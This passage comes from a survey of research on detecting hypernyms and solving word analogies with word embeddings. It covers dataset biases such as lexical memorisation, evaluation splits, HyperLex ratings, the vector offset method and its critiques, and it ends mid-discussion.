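Some of those successes came from the way BLESS is built. SLQS separated hypernyms from parts almost perfectly on BLESS, although it is weak at this elsewhere. All 200 starting nouns in BLESS are fairly specific, so its wholes are things like goldfish, which are seldom more general than their parts. On a data set that includes pairs such as (eye, animal), SLQS fell to thirteenth among the measures for this task. BLESS also reuses hypernyms, with only 129 different ones in the 1,185 hypernym pairs that Shwartz and colleagues used for testing. Many are general words such as "animal" and "object". A program with a list of those 129 words could do well without comparing the two words of a pair.

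### Classifiers that judged the words separately

From 2012, many researchers trained classifiers on labelled word pairs instead of designing a measure. A classifier takes a single list of numbers as input, and researchers commonly used one of two methods to make that list from a pair of embeddings. Concatenation puts one embedding after the other, so two embeddings of 300 numbers make a list of 600. The difference method subtracts one embedding from the other, number by number, which gives a list of 300.

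*Hypernyms under Siege* tested classifiers with concatenated embeddings by having them separate BLESS hypernyms from one other relation at a time. Their average precision over the top 100 pairs was 0.995 to 1.000, while the best unsupervised measures scored 0.818 to 0.939 on the same pairs.

In 2015 Omer Levy and colleagues argued that such classifiers had learned which words are typical hypernyms, not how the two words in a pair are related. A classifier trained on (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal) can get all three right by accepting any pair that ends in "animal", but it will then also accept (sofa, animal). Levy and colleagues called this lexical memorisation.

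For simple classifiers, one can see the problem in the arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a learned weight, adds the results, and accepts the pair if the total is above a threshold. Roller and Erk (2016), in *Relations such as Hypernymy*, write out the calculation for concatenation. With x for the embedding of the narrow word, y for that of the broad word, and a and b for the two halves of the weights, the score is

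s(x, y) = a·x + b·y.

One part depends only on x and the other only on y. Nothing in the formula compares the two words. Difference has the same defect, since b·(y − x) is just b·y − b·x. It follows that

s(cat, animal) + s(sofa, furniture) = s(cat, furniture) + s(sofa, animal),

because both sides add up the same four numbers. Suppose the threshold is zero and the classifier accepts both correct pairs. The left side is then positive, so at least one score on the right must be positive too. No linear classifier of this type can accept the two correct pairs and also reject both of the crossed ones, however much data it trains on.

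*Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* (Vu and Shwartz, 2018) shows that the missing comparison mattered little on BLESS. Vu and Shwartz trained classifiers to name the relation in each word pair, and gave some of them only the second word. The best linear classifier given only the second word had an F1 of 84.4, while the best score with both words concatenated was 83.8.

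### The lexical split and HypeNET

Researchers usually divide a data set at random into a training and a test part. Many test pairs then contain a word from the training part, so a classifier can raise its score by memorising typical hypernyms. In a lexical split, no word occurs in both parts. If (dog, animal) is in the training part, neither "dog" nor "animal" may appear in any test pair. Researchers must discard pairs that combine a training word with a test word, and Levy and colleagues lost about half of their pairs this way.

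In their paper on path-based methods, Shwartz and colleagues tested their system, HypeNET, and its rivals on both kinds of split. HypeNET updates the idea behind Hearst's patterns. For each pair of words, it takes all the Wikipedia sentences that contain both and extracts the grammatical path between them. In "A parrot is a bird", the path runs from "parrot" through "is" to "bird". A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, turns each path into a vector. HypeNET then averages the pair's vectors, giving frequent paths more weight, and a classifier decides whether the second word is a hypernym of the first. Because similar paths get similar vectors, HypeNET can treat "X is a magazine published in" and "X is a film directed by" as related evidence, whereas Snow's method had to learn each path separately. An integrated version also gives the classifier the embeddings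 of the two words.

The data set had 70,679 pairs, with four wrong pairs for every correct one. Its wrong pairs were words related in some other way, which makes them harder to reject than random words. The F1 scores were:

| Method | Random split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|
| Snow's learned paths | 0.589 | 0.556 |
| Concatenated embeddings | 0.746 | 0.637 |
| HypeNET, paths only | 0.761 | 0.660 |
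| HypeNET, paths and embeddings | 0.901 | 0.700 |

Concatenation's score fell by 0.109 on the lexical split, in line with what Levy and colleagues had argued. The integrated HypeNET's score fell by nearly twice as much, mainly because its recall dropped from 0.890 to 0.617. Shwartz and colleagues found that the network learned specific paths on the random split, such as "X is Y published" for magazines, but on the lexical split it learned only the general path "X is Y", which also fits a sentence like "Chocolate is a big problem". They do not attribute the network's lower score to lexical memorisation.

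That explanation fits the path-only version, which did not take the two words themselves as input and still lost 0.101 in F1. It is less convincing for the integrated version. Adding the embeddings raised F1 by 0.140 on the random split but by only 0.040 on the lexical split, so most of their benefit seems to have depended on words that appeared in the training data. Some of the losses may also come from having less data, since the lexical split left 20,335 training pairs out of 49,475. Snow's method lost only 0.033 under the same conditions, although a simple classifier may need fewer examples than a neural network.

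The integrated system still had trouble telling which word in a pair was the hypernym. On the random split, 29% of the pairs it wrongly accepted were hypernym pairs in reverse order, and 21% were synonyms. In many of the reversed pairs, the two words were close in meaning. For instance, WordNet lists "fiction" as a hypernym of "story", but HypeNET treated "story" as the hypernym.

Shwartz and colleagues also defended the random split. They argued that in practice a program's training data usually includes at least one of the two words, and that it helps to know that "animal" is often a hypernym. This is reasonable if the purpose is to extend a dictionary. But in a test of whether the program can recognise the relation between two words, the same knowledge lets it answer correctly without doing so.

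### What the classifiers had learned instead

After Levy and colleagues' argument, it was still unclear why the classifiers did so well, and Roller and Erk looked for the answer in the learned weights. They had built their embeddings by compressing counts of grammatical contexts, which also produced a vector for each context. They could therefore compare the half of the weights applied to the broad word with both word and context vectors.

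If the classifier had only memorised its training words, those words should have been the closest to its weights, but few of them were. For a classifier trained on BLESS, the six contexts closest to the weights all had the form "such as X", for example "such as submarine", "such as ship" and "such as seal". The classifier had learned Hearst's first pattern from only embeddings and labelled pairs. It gave a high score to "animal" because people often write "animals such as…".

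This explains how a classifier can recognise a typical hypernym that did not appear in its training examples, but it does not answer the objection about pairs. Hearst's pattern connects two particular words in one sentence. The classifier uses only the fact that "such as" often follows "animals", without any information about whether "cats" or "sofas" comes next.

Roller and Erk therefore built a model that also compares the two words. It trains a classifier, subtracts what that classifier relied on from every embedding, and trains again, so each round relies on new evidence. On BLESS, the second round picked up "including". For each round, a final classifier receives the similarity of the two words, a score for each word, and the difference between the scores. With no word shared between training and test, this model raised F1 over concatenation from 0.612 to 0.631 on BLESS and from 0.794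 to 0.901 on LEDS. Cosine alone scored 0.208 on BLESS and 0.787 on LEDS. LEDS consists of correct WordNet pairs and random rearrangements of them. A rearrangement usually pairs two dissimilar words, so similarity is enough to reject most of the wrong pairs in LEDS, but it can't distinguish a hypernym from the other related words in BLESS.

*Hypernyms under Siege*, by Shwartz and colleagues, questioned the lexical split. Their split kept about 70% of each data set and used roughly nine tenths of that for training. The classifiers' scores fell only a little, and Shwartz and colleagues suspected that Levy and colleagues had found large drops because of small training sets. But the classifiers could still be relying on the candidate hypernym alone, without comparing it with the other word. In BLESS, for example, "device" is in the training part and "appliance" is in the test part, and the two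 have similar embeddings. A classifier that has learned to accept any word in that region of the embedding space as a hypernym will accept "appliance" without having seen it.

They therefore tried a more direct test, replacing the hypernyms in correct BLESS pairs with hypernyms from other pairs to make 139 wrong pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon). The best classifier accepted 121 of them. Its average precision over the top 100 pairs fell from 0.995 to 0.575. The best unsupervised measure, which combines Weeds and Weir's score with cosine, rose from 0.818 to 0.882. The other wrong answers were all random nouns, which made the task easy for the unsupervised measure. Even so, the classifier's failure is hard to explain if it had learned to compare the words.

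Vu and Shwartz made a simple improvement by also giving the classifier the products of the corresponding numbers in the two embeddings. The sum of these products is the numerator of the cosine formula, so even a linear classifier can take similarity into account. They tested this on unfamiliar topics by holding out one of BLESS's 17 topics at a time. Adding the products to the concatenated embeddings raised the best linear classifier's F1 from 69.9 to 77.0. The second word alone had given 70.9, so using both words helped only when the products were included. On ROOT09, a data set that already contains swapped pairs, the products raised the best linear score from 65.9 to 84.6.

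Nickel, Kiela and Roller (2018) found in *Hearst Patterns Revisited* that, among methods that need no labelled pairs, simple ones based on text patterns consistently did better than distributional ones on common test sets.

### HyperLex and graded entailment

All these tests treat the relation as either present or absent. Since Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s, psychologists have known that people regard some members of a category as more central than others. The HyperLex data set, by Vulić and colleagues, contains graded ratings of this kind for 2,616 word pairs. More than 600 native English speakers answered questions of the form "Is X a type of Y?" by moving a slider. Each pair received at least ten ratings, and the published averages run from 0 to 10.

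| Pair | Average rating |
|---|---|
| chemistry, science | 10.0 |
| cat, animal | 10.0 |
| snake, animal | 8.75 |
| crab, animal | 7.27 |
| thesis, statement | 6.17 |
| shore, beach | 3.33 |
| vehicle, motorcycle | 1.09 |
| plant, animal | 0.13 |

Vulić and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Spearman's correlation, which compares how two people rank the pairs and is 1 when the rankings are identical. It averaged 0.854 between two raters, and 0.864 between one rater and the average of the others. Agreement was about as high within a single type of pair, such as words one step apart in WordNet, so it did not depend on easy contrasts between related and unrelated words. Raters also gave the correct order the higher rating in 94% of the hypernym pairs they rated in both directions. For example, they rated "computer" as a type of "machine" at 9.83, and "machine" as a type of "computer"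 at 2.43. They were less sure about near-synonyms, and rated "explorer" as a type of "navigator" slightly higher than the reverse.

A rating in the middle of the scale is hard to interpret. The 7.27 for "crab" could mean that a crab is certainly an animal but not a typical one, or that some raters doubted whether it is an animal. Vulić and colleagues deliberately did not ask raters to separate these two judgments, which would have made the task harder. If a crab is in the garden, then an animal is in the garden, and this inference is no weaker than the same inference about a cat. HyperLex therefore measures how readily people place a word in a category better than it measures which inferences they would accept.

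Programs predicted the human ratings poorly. Weeds and Weir's measure had a correlation of only 0.162 with them, lower than the 0.279 of a baseline that did little more than compare how often the two words occur in Wikipedia. The best ready-made embeddings reached 0.320. The same embeddings had a correlation of 0.742 with human ratings on SimLex-999, a test of similarity on which two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.673. So by 2016 embeddings could match people at judging whether two words are similar, but were still far behind them at judging whether one is a type of the other.

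HyperLex is large enough to train regression models, which predict a rating instead of a yes or no, and it has both a random and a lexical split. In *Relational Word Embeddings*, Camacho-Collados, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2019) trained such models on the lexical split with several kinds of embedding. The best correlation was about 0.39, while some published results on the random split were above 0.50. The comparison is rough because the models differed and the 2019 test left out some pairs.

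The pair (plant, animal) shows how a regression model can go wrong. In the examples that Vulić and colleagues list for "animal", every word except "plant" has a rating above 7 out of 10. They warn that a model trained on such pairs may give a very high score to any pair ending in "animal". Such a model would rate a plant as a good example of an animal, though people rated the pair 0.13. A linear model could avoid this mistake only by giving "plant" a very low value as the narrower word in a pair, and it would then also underrate "plant" as a type of organism.

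## Word analogies and vector arithmetic, 2003 to 2014

Unlike a hypernym test, a four-term analogy such as man : king :: woman : ? does not state the relation being tested. Anyone answering it has to infer the relation from the first pair and apply it to the third word. Psychologists had a geometric account of how people do this decades before programs did the same arithmetic with word embeddings.

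### The parallelogram model

Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973), in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, started from a map of animals. Nancy Henley had asked people to rate how different the members of each pair of 30 mammals were, and had used the ratings to place the mammals in a three-dimensional space, with similar animals close together. Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed that A is to B as C is to D when the step from A to B has the same length and direction as the step from C to D. The ideal answer to A : B :: C : ? is then the point

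I = C + B − A,

which forms a parallelogram with the other three. There may be no animal at that point, so the best answer is the one nearest to it.

To test this, they drew animals at random to make thirty problems, such as rat : pig :: goat : ?, and offered four answers at different distances from the ideal point. For the goat these were, from nearest to farthest, cow, sheep, rabbit and chimpanzee. Thirty-five students ranked the answers, and 71% of their first choices went to the nearest animal, where guessing would have given 25%. Rumelhart and Abrahamson also proposed an exact rule for the probability of choosing answer i, which lies at distance dᵢ from the ideal point:

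P(i) = e^(−αdᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−αdⱼ)

An α of 2.9 fitted the first choices best. At that value, students should choose an animal about a quarter as often as one half a unit closer to the ideal point. Half a unit is roughly the distance between a camel and an antelope on Henley's map. The predicted and actual numbers of first choices correlated at 0.93.

The results support the model for a narrow kind of analogy. A rat and a pig have no particular relation beyond differing in size and a few other respects. The model also determined which answer counted as best, and the students had only four animals to choose from.

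### Analogies from a college entrance exam

Peter Turney, a researcher at Canada's National Research Council, used analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. *Similarity of Semantic Relations* (Turney, 2006) gives "mason is to stone" as a typical question. The right choice is "carpenter is to wood", and the wrong ones include "soldier is to gun" and "teacher is to chalk". There were 374 questions with five choices each, so random guessing would get about 20% right.

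Similarity between single words helps with an analogy between masons and carpenters, but not with one such as traffic : street :: water : riverbed, because traffic is not much like water. Turney and colleagues therefore compared the relations themselves. In 2003 they combined 13 programs to answer SAT questions. The best program represented a pair of words by the phrases that join them. It put each of 64 joining terms, such as "of" and "for", between the two words in both orders, and counted the web pages that contained each of the 128 resulting phrases. It measured how similar two pairs' relations were by the cosine between their lists of counts. This method alone answered 47% of the questions correctly.

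Latent relational analysis, which Turney developed next, finds its own joining phrases. For the pair quart : volume, it works as follows:

1. It replaces one word at a time with similar words from a thesaurus, which gives 20 alternative pairs, and keeps the three that occur together most often. Here they are gallon : volume, liter : volume and, by mistake, pumping : volume.
2. It searches about 50 billion words of web text for short phrases that begin with one word of a pair and end with the other, such as "volume in quarts".
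3. It turns the phrases into patterns by replacing some of the words in the middle with wildcards, keeps the 4,000 patterns that the most pairs share, and counts each in both orders. Every pair now has a list of 8,000 numbers.
4. It gives more weight to patterns whose frequency varies a lot from pair to pair, and compresses each list to 300 numbers, which reduces noise.
5. To compare quart : volume with mile : distance, it calculates the cosine for all 16 combinations of the original and alternative pairs. It then averages the cosines that are at least as high as the one for the two original pairs.

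This last step removes "pumping", whose cosines are all below the original 0.525. The averages for the five choices are:

| Choice | Similarity to quart : volume |
|---|---|
| mile : distance | 0.677 |
| friction : heat | 0.428 |
| decade : century | 0.389 |
| day : night | 0.374 |
| part : whole | 0.370 |

The program chose mile : distance, the correct answer. It answered 210 of the 374 questions correctly (56%), while college-bound high school seniors averaged about 57%. *Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis* is an earlier report on the method.

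The human figure of 57% is an estimate, however, because nobody had given these 374 questions to a group of applicants. It is the average on all the verbal questions in the SAT, and Turney assumed that the analogies were about as hard as the other kinds. The program scored 61% on the 190 questions from official tests and 51% on the others. The evidence shows only that the program was roughly level with an average applicant on this type of question.

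A classifier could do well on BLESS without comparing the words of a pair, but at least one simple shortcut failed on the SAT questions. Turney tried always choosing the pair whose words occur together most often, and this scored 12%, well below guessing. The exam's designers had apparently picked wrong answers that would defeat this strategy. The best measure of similarity between single words scored 35%, so the similarity between words like "mason" and "carpenter" explains only part of the 56%.

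Like Hearst's patterns, latent relational analysis depends on finding the two words close together in text. The alternative pairs reduce this problem, and without them the program skipped 22 questions instead of 4. The program took nine days to process the 374 questions and could only compare pairs that someone had supplied. The SAT dropped analogies in 2005, but researchers kept using the old questions, including to test GPT-3 in 2020.

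### Degrees of a relation

An SAT question has one right choice, although some pairs are better examples of a relation than others. A task in the SemEval contests of 2012, Measuring Degrees of Relational Similarity, asked programs to grade pairs, much as HyperLex later did for hypernyms. It covered 79 relations in ten broad classes. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, list examples from each class, including these:

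| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| class and member | flower : tulip |
| object and component | car : engine |
| contrary | old : young |
| cause and effect | joke : laughter |
| sign and what it signifies | siren : danger |

For each relation, a program received a few typical pairs, usually three, and had to rank several dozen others by how well they fit the relation. Suppose the typical pairs are king : crown and police : badge, and the program has to grade wife : ring. It can score wife : ring as an analogy with each typical pair and average the two scores. The program is given all the candidate pairs, so it never has to find "ring" among all the words of English.

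### The Microsoft and Google questions

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues made the task harder by removing the answer choices. Mikolov published one set of questions with two researchers at Microsoft and a larger set with colleagues at Google. In both, the program has to pick the fourth word of the analogy from its whole vocabulary, which may contain hundreds of thousands of words.

| Set | Questions | Example |
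|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 8,000 | good : best :: smart : smartest |
| Google, semantic | 8,869 | Athens : Greece :: Oslo : Norway |
| Google, syntactic | 10,675 | walking : walked :: swimming : swam |

"Syntactic" here mostly means a change in the form of a word. The Microsoft questions are all of this kind and cover adjectives, nouns and verbs. The Google set has nine syntactic relations, such as plurals and comparatives, and five semantic ones. Three of the semantic relations concern places: common capitals, all capitals, and American cities with their states. The other two are currencies and pairs of male and female terms, such as brother and sister. The Google set does not include the "is a kind of" relation.

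In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) describe building the Google set by listing word pairs with the same relation by hand and then joining the pairs to each other to form questions. This turned 68 American cities and their states into about 2,500 questions, so many of the questions rest on few facts. By the counts in Linzen (2016), *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the three relations about places supply 85% of the semantic questions, so the semantic score mostly measures performance on geography.

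To answer a : b :: c : ?, the vector offset method uses Rumelhart and Abrahamson's formula with word embeddings in place of Henley's map. It chooses the word d that maximises

cos(d, b − a + c),

where each letter stands for the embedding of a word and d may not be a, b or c.

A made-up example with two numbers per word shows the arithmetic. Let man be (1, 1), woman (1, 1.4), king (3, 1), queen (3, 2) and prince (3, 0.7). For man : king :: woman : ?, the target is

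king − man + woman = (3 − 1 + 1, 1 − 1 + 1.4) = (3, 1.4).

The cosine between queen and the target is

(3 × 3 + 2 × 1.4) / (√13 × √10.96) = 11.8 / 11.94 = 0.989.

Prince has a cosine similarity of 0.979 to the target, lower than queen's, so queen is the answer once the three question words are excluded. The answer only has to be the candidate closest in angle to the target, so queen qualifies even though it doesn't lie exactly there.

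Mikolov and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was the exact word in the key, so synonyms counted as mistakes and a perfect score was unlikely. They used the questions to compare four ways of learning embeddings, two of which became word2vec. One of these, CBOW, predicts a word from the words around it. The other, Skip-gram, predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle. With the same training text and 640 numbers per word, the accuracies in percent were:

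| Source of the embeddings | Google, semantic | Google, syntactic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| recurrent neural network | 9 | 36 | 35 |
| feedforward neural network | 23 | 53 | 47 |
| CBOW | 24 | 64 | 61 |
| Skip-gram | 55 | 59 | 56 |

Trained on six billion words of news, with a vector of 1,000 numbers for each word, Skip-gram answered 65.6% of the whole Google set correctly and CBOW 63.7%. Given copper and its symbol Cu, a Skip-gram model correctly gave Zn for zinc and Au for gold, but wrongly gave "plutonium" for uranium.

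GloVe, published by Stanford researchers in 2014, learns its embeddings from a table of how often words occur near each other across a whole body of text. Its developers reported 75% on the Google set, though they had also used more text. Such totals average over large differences between relations. *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (Montalvão, 2022) estimated the accuracy of one set of GloVe embeddings from how high the right word ranked among the candidates. The estimates were 81% for the capitals of the world, 69% for comparatives and 0.5% for currencies.

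### Adding or multiplying similarities

The vector offset method looks less mysterious after some algebra. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, point out that Mikolov and colleagues had scaled every embedding to length 1. The cosine is then

cos(d, b − a + c) = (d·b − d·a + d·c) / |b − a + c|,

and the denominator is the same for every candidate d. The method therefore chooses the word that maximises

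cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c).

In other words, it looks for a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man".

Written this way, the formula has an obvious weakness, which is that one large similarity can outweigh the other two. Levy and Goldberg's example is London : England :: Baghdad : ?, which the method answered with "Mosul", another Iraqi city, instead of "Iraq". They proposed multiplying and dividing the similarities:

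cos(d, b) × cos(d, c) / (cos(d, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Cosines between embeddings can be negative, so for embeddings Levy and Goldberg first rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The figures below come from vectors of weighted context counts, which have no negative numbers:

| Candidate | Similarity to England | Similarity to London | Similarity to Baghdad | Added | Multiplied |
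|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosul | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Iraq | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

Iraq's similarity to England is 58% higher than Mosul's, because Iraq and England are both countries, but the difference is only 0.018. Mosul's similarity to Baghdad is only 18% higher than Iraq's, but the difference is 0.038, so Mosul gets the higher sum. Multiplication compares ratios instead of differences, so it ranks Iraq higher.

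Levy and Goldberg tested both formulas on Skip-gram embeddings and on the count vectors, using the same Wikipedia text for both. They also tried a third formula, cos(d − c, b − a), which considers only whether the two steps point the same way. The accuracies in percent were:

| Formula | Embeddings, Microsoft | Embeddings, Google | Counts, Microsoft | Counts, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adding | 54.0 | 62.7 | 29.0 | 45.1 |
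| multiplying | 59.1 | 66.7 | 56.8 | 68.2 |
| direction only | 9.3 | 14.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Plain counts did slightly better than embeddings on the Google set when the analogy score multiplied word similarities instead of adding them. Levy and Goldberg concluded that the neural network had preserved patterns already in the counts rather than discovering them.

They also found that the same few wrong answers kept coming up. The embeddings wrongly gave "Fresno" as the answer to 82 of the questions about cities and states. Wrong answers that came up at least ten times within a relation made up 39% of the embeddings' errors.

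### Relations as directions

Many researchers took the 2013 results as evidence that an embedding space encodes each relation as a direction. If the steps from "man" to "woman", "king" to "queen", and "brother" to "sister" are nearly the same, then that shared step represents the difference in gender. *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) describes this as a linear structure that captures the relation between pairs of words.

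The evidence was striking because word2vec was not trained on analogies. Unlike Turney's program, which needed phrases that joined the two words of a pair, word2vec never compared pairs, and the relations seemed to be a by-product. A random guess from a large vocabulary is almost never right, so 60% could not be luck. Mikolov and colleagues also found that averaging the steps from ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten points, as expected if each pair's step were a shared step plus noise.

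The low scores in the last row of Levy and Goldberg's table are consistent with this interpretation, but they show that direction alone is not enough to find the answer. In the example with two numbers per word, the step from "man" to "woman" is (0, 0.4) and the step from "king" to "queen" is (0, 1), so both have the same direction. The step from "king" to a word at (3, 50) would also have that direction, even though the word is far from anything royal. For this reason, Levy and Goldberg expected the direction-only formula to find female words, but not necessarily royal ones. On the SemEval task, where every candidate is already a related pair, the same formula scored 45%, compared with 38% for adding.

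Before the Google set, papers usually compared embeddings by printing a few words with their nearest neighbours and leaving readers to judge. The analogy questions gave a single score, which researchers could calculate without building a translation program or a search engine around the embeddings. Mikolov and colleagues put the questions online and later released the word2vec code. The score also rose with larger embeddings and more text. On the questions that used only common words, CBOW scored 13% with 50 numbers per word and 24 million words of text, and 50% with 600 numbers per word and 783 million words. Mikolov and colleagues expected embeddings with higher scores to be more useful, but did not test this.

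In 2016 Linzen called the method a standard evaluation tool. The Association for Computational Linguistics page *Google analogy test set (State of the art)* lists published results in chronological order. Most of these comparisons use total scores, which weight every question equally. The set has 4,524 questions about world capitals and 506 about male and female terms, so a ten-point gain on capitals raises the total about nine times as much as a ten-point gain on gender.

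## What the vector analogy score measures, 2014 to 2025

If each relation has its own direction in an embedding space, word pairs that share a relation should have matching offsets, where an offset is the step from one word to the other. By the mid-2010s it was still unclear why offsets would match, or how much matching offsets contributed to scores on the Google questions.

### Why offsets match at all

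The explanations start from counts of neighbouring words. In a second paper of 2014, Levy and Goldberg worked out what Skip-gram embeddings approximate. The answer is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) ]

PMI is 0 if c occurs near w exactly as often as expected by chance, and positive if it occurs more often. Skip-gram learns two vectors for every word, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a neighbour. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) restates the result that training reaches its optimum when the product of w's first vector and c's second vector equals PMI(w, c) minus a constant. An embedding is therefore roughly a compressed list of PMI values, one for every possible neighbour.

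This turns the analogy into a statement about text. PMI(w, c) equals log p(c | w) − log p(c), and the second part cancels when one word's list is subtracted from another's. The four lists form an exact parallelogram if, for every neighbour c,

p(c | king) / p(c | man) = p(c | queen) / p(c | woman).

If "throne" is 50 times as common near "king" as near "man", for example, it must also be 50 times as common near "queen" as near "woman". This does not explain why text should have this property.

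Allen and Hospedales looked for the reason in paraphrase. On their definition, "king" paraphrases the pair "man" and "royal" if the words found near "king" are distributed like the words found where "man" and "royal" occur together. The analogy king − man + woman = queen can be rearranged as king + woman = queen + man, and they proved that for PMI lists

queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error.

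The paraphrase error is small if "king" and "woman", when they occur together, appear near the same words as "queen" and "man" do. The dependence error is small if "king" and "woman" occur together about as often, relative to chance, as "queen" and "man" do.

The equation holds however large the errors are, so it explains the analogies only if the errors are small in real text. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, measured them in 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Of the word pairs that the theory requires for one large set of analogies, only 16% occurred together within a window of five words. Yet word2vec reached its usual accuracy after training on the same text with the same window. For pairs that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar ranked 100 million possible pairs by how closely they paraphrased the first pair. The pair from the analogy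 should have come near the top, but its average rank was between about 700,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation. These results make paraphrase an unlikely reason for word2vec's success, since word2vec succeeded without reliable counts of these pairs. They do not refute the equation, because Allen and Hospedales had assumed a text and a window large enough to give reliable counts.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, proposed a simpler model, in which a word is a bundle of yes-or-no attributes such as feminine or royal. Each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. To find how often two words occur together, compared with chance, one multiplies one factor per attribute. Suppose the factor is 1.5 when the two words agree on an attribute and 0.5 when they differ. For the neighbour "duchess",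 which is feminine and royal, the model gives:

| Word | Factor for gender | Factor for royalty | Frequency near "duchess", relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| woman | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| king | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| queen | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

The change from masculine to feminine triples the frequency in both cases, from "man" to "woman" and from "king" to "queen". PMI is a logarithm, so it rises by log 3 both times. For every other neighbour, PMI also changes by the same amount in both cases, either log 3 or −log 3, so the two offsets are identical. Without the logarithm they would differ, because the frequency rises by 0.5 in one case and by 1.5 in the other. This fits Korchinski and colleagues' finding that, with counts from Wikipedia, embeddings built from logarithms solved more analogies than embeddings built from the plain ratios. In the model, the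 analogies are exact once an embedding has as many numbers as there are attributes. They also hold when random noise disturbs the counts and when most possible combinations of attributes have no word.

### Removing the pairs from the text

The model also accounts for how embeddings can capture the relation between capitals and countries even without sentences that mention both, such as "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal". In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) deleted every sentence in a collection of web text that contained both words of a pair from the relation under test, then trained new embeddings on the rest. Average accuracy on the semantic relations of the Google set fell only from 51.9% to 43.7%. In a stricter version, they deleted every sentence with any two words from the relation's whole vocabulary,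 and added other sentences to keep each word about as frequent as before. Accuracy was then 42.7%.

The losses were uneven. The score on world capitals fell from 49.4% to 31.3% in the milder version, but many of the new mistakes were near misses. For the analogy "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to ?", the retrained embeddings ranked Barcelona first, Valencia second and Madrid fifth. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the embeddings learn features of each word separately, such as being a busy city or having government buildings, and that the relation follows from those features.

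In the model of Korchinski and colleagues, analogies survive the deletion of the gender pairs because those pairs fill few cells in the table of co-occurrence counts. Eight two-valued attributes allow 256 words, so the table has 65,536 cells. Each word has only one counterpart that differs from it in gender alone, so the gender pairs fill 256 cells, or 0.4% of the table. The other cells still show which words tend to occur near feminine words and which near masculine ones. When Korchinski and colleagues blanked the cells of the analogy pairs in Wikipedia's counts, accuracy hardly changed.

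They acknowledge that the model simplifies a great deal. It leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes arranged in a hierarchy, which would matter for hypernyms. It also explains why offsets should be parallel but doesn't show how parallel they are in a real embedding, which critics of the test had been examining since 2014.

### King minus man plus woman is king

In the example with two numbers per word, the target king − man + woman is (3, 1.4). "Queen" has a cosine of 0.989 with the target, but "king" has a cosine of 0.993. The formula alone therefore returns "king", and "queen" is the answer only because the standard procedure excludes the three words in the question.

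Real embeddings behave the same way. When Linzen ran the Google questions without the rule, the nearest word to the target was the third question word 93% of the time and the second 5% of the time. (In the Google set's question man : woman :: king : ?, the third word is "king".) In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) repeated the test with Google's news embeddings. Accuracy fell from 74% to 21% with the adding formula, and from 75% to 47% with the multiplying one.

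Linzen argues that barring a program from answering with a word from the question, which a person would not do either, can make it better at analogies while making its score worse evidence about the geometry of the space. If "queen" is the nearest neighbour of "king", a program that cannot answer "king" will probably answer "queen" whichever direction the offset from "king" points.

To measure this effect, Linzen proposed baselines that leave out part of the question. One returns the nearest neighbour of the third word and ignores the first pair altogether. Another looks for a word similar to both the second and the third word but ignores the first, so it has no offset to use. Linzen trained three Skip-gram embeddings that differed in how many words on each side counted as neighbours. Their accuracies in percent, with the baselines worked out from the margins Linzen gives, were:

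| Neighbours on each side | Offset method | Second and third words only | Third word only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 | 24 |
| 10 | 58 | 32 | 25 |

The offset method beat both baselines on every relation, so the offsets contributed something to the scores. The embedding with two neighbours had the lowest total score but the largest margin over the baselines, and so the best evidence of consistent offsets.

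The offset method's margin over the baselines also depends on the relation. With a context window of five words on each side, taking the nearest neighbour of a singular noun gave the right plural 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which moves the target in the wrong direction, still gave the right plural 45% of the time. A high score on plurals therefore mostly shows that words like "banana" and "bananas" have similar embeddings. The baselines did poorly on superlatives, so success there depends much more on the offset.

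Linzen also reversed the questions. For example, Athens : Greece :: Oslo : ? (Norway) became Greece : Athens :: Norway : ? (Oslo), which uses the same offset in the opposite direction. A pure test of offsets should give equal scores in both directions, but accuracy fell by 11 points on average. It fell further for some relations, from 90% to 53% for common capitals and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. Across relations, these changes correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the baseline that uses only the third word. The score therefore depends partly on how many other words lie close to the word where the search begins.

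Montalvão expressed the contribution of each clue in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one word out of 400,000 without any clue takes 18.6 bits. With one set of GloVe embeddings, knowing that the answer is similar to the third word supplied 15.3 bits on average over the Google relations, and the offset added only 1.8. The contrast is a little unfair to the offset, because the first clue mostly rules out words that nobody would consider. Only about 3.3 bits remain after it, and the offset supplies more than half of them. Montalvão's estimates again differ widely between relations:

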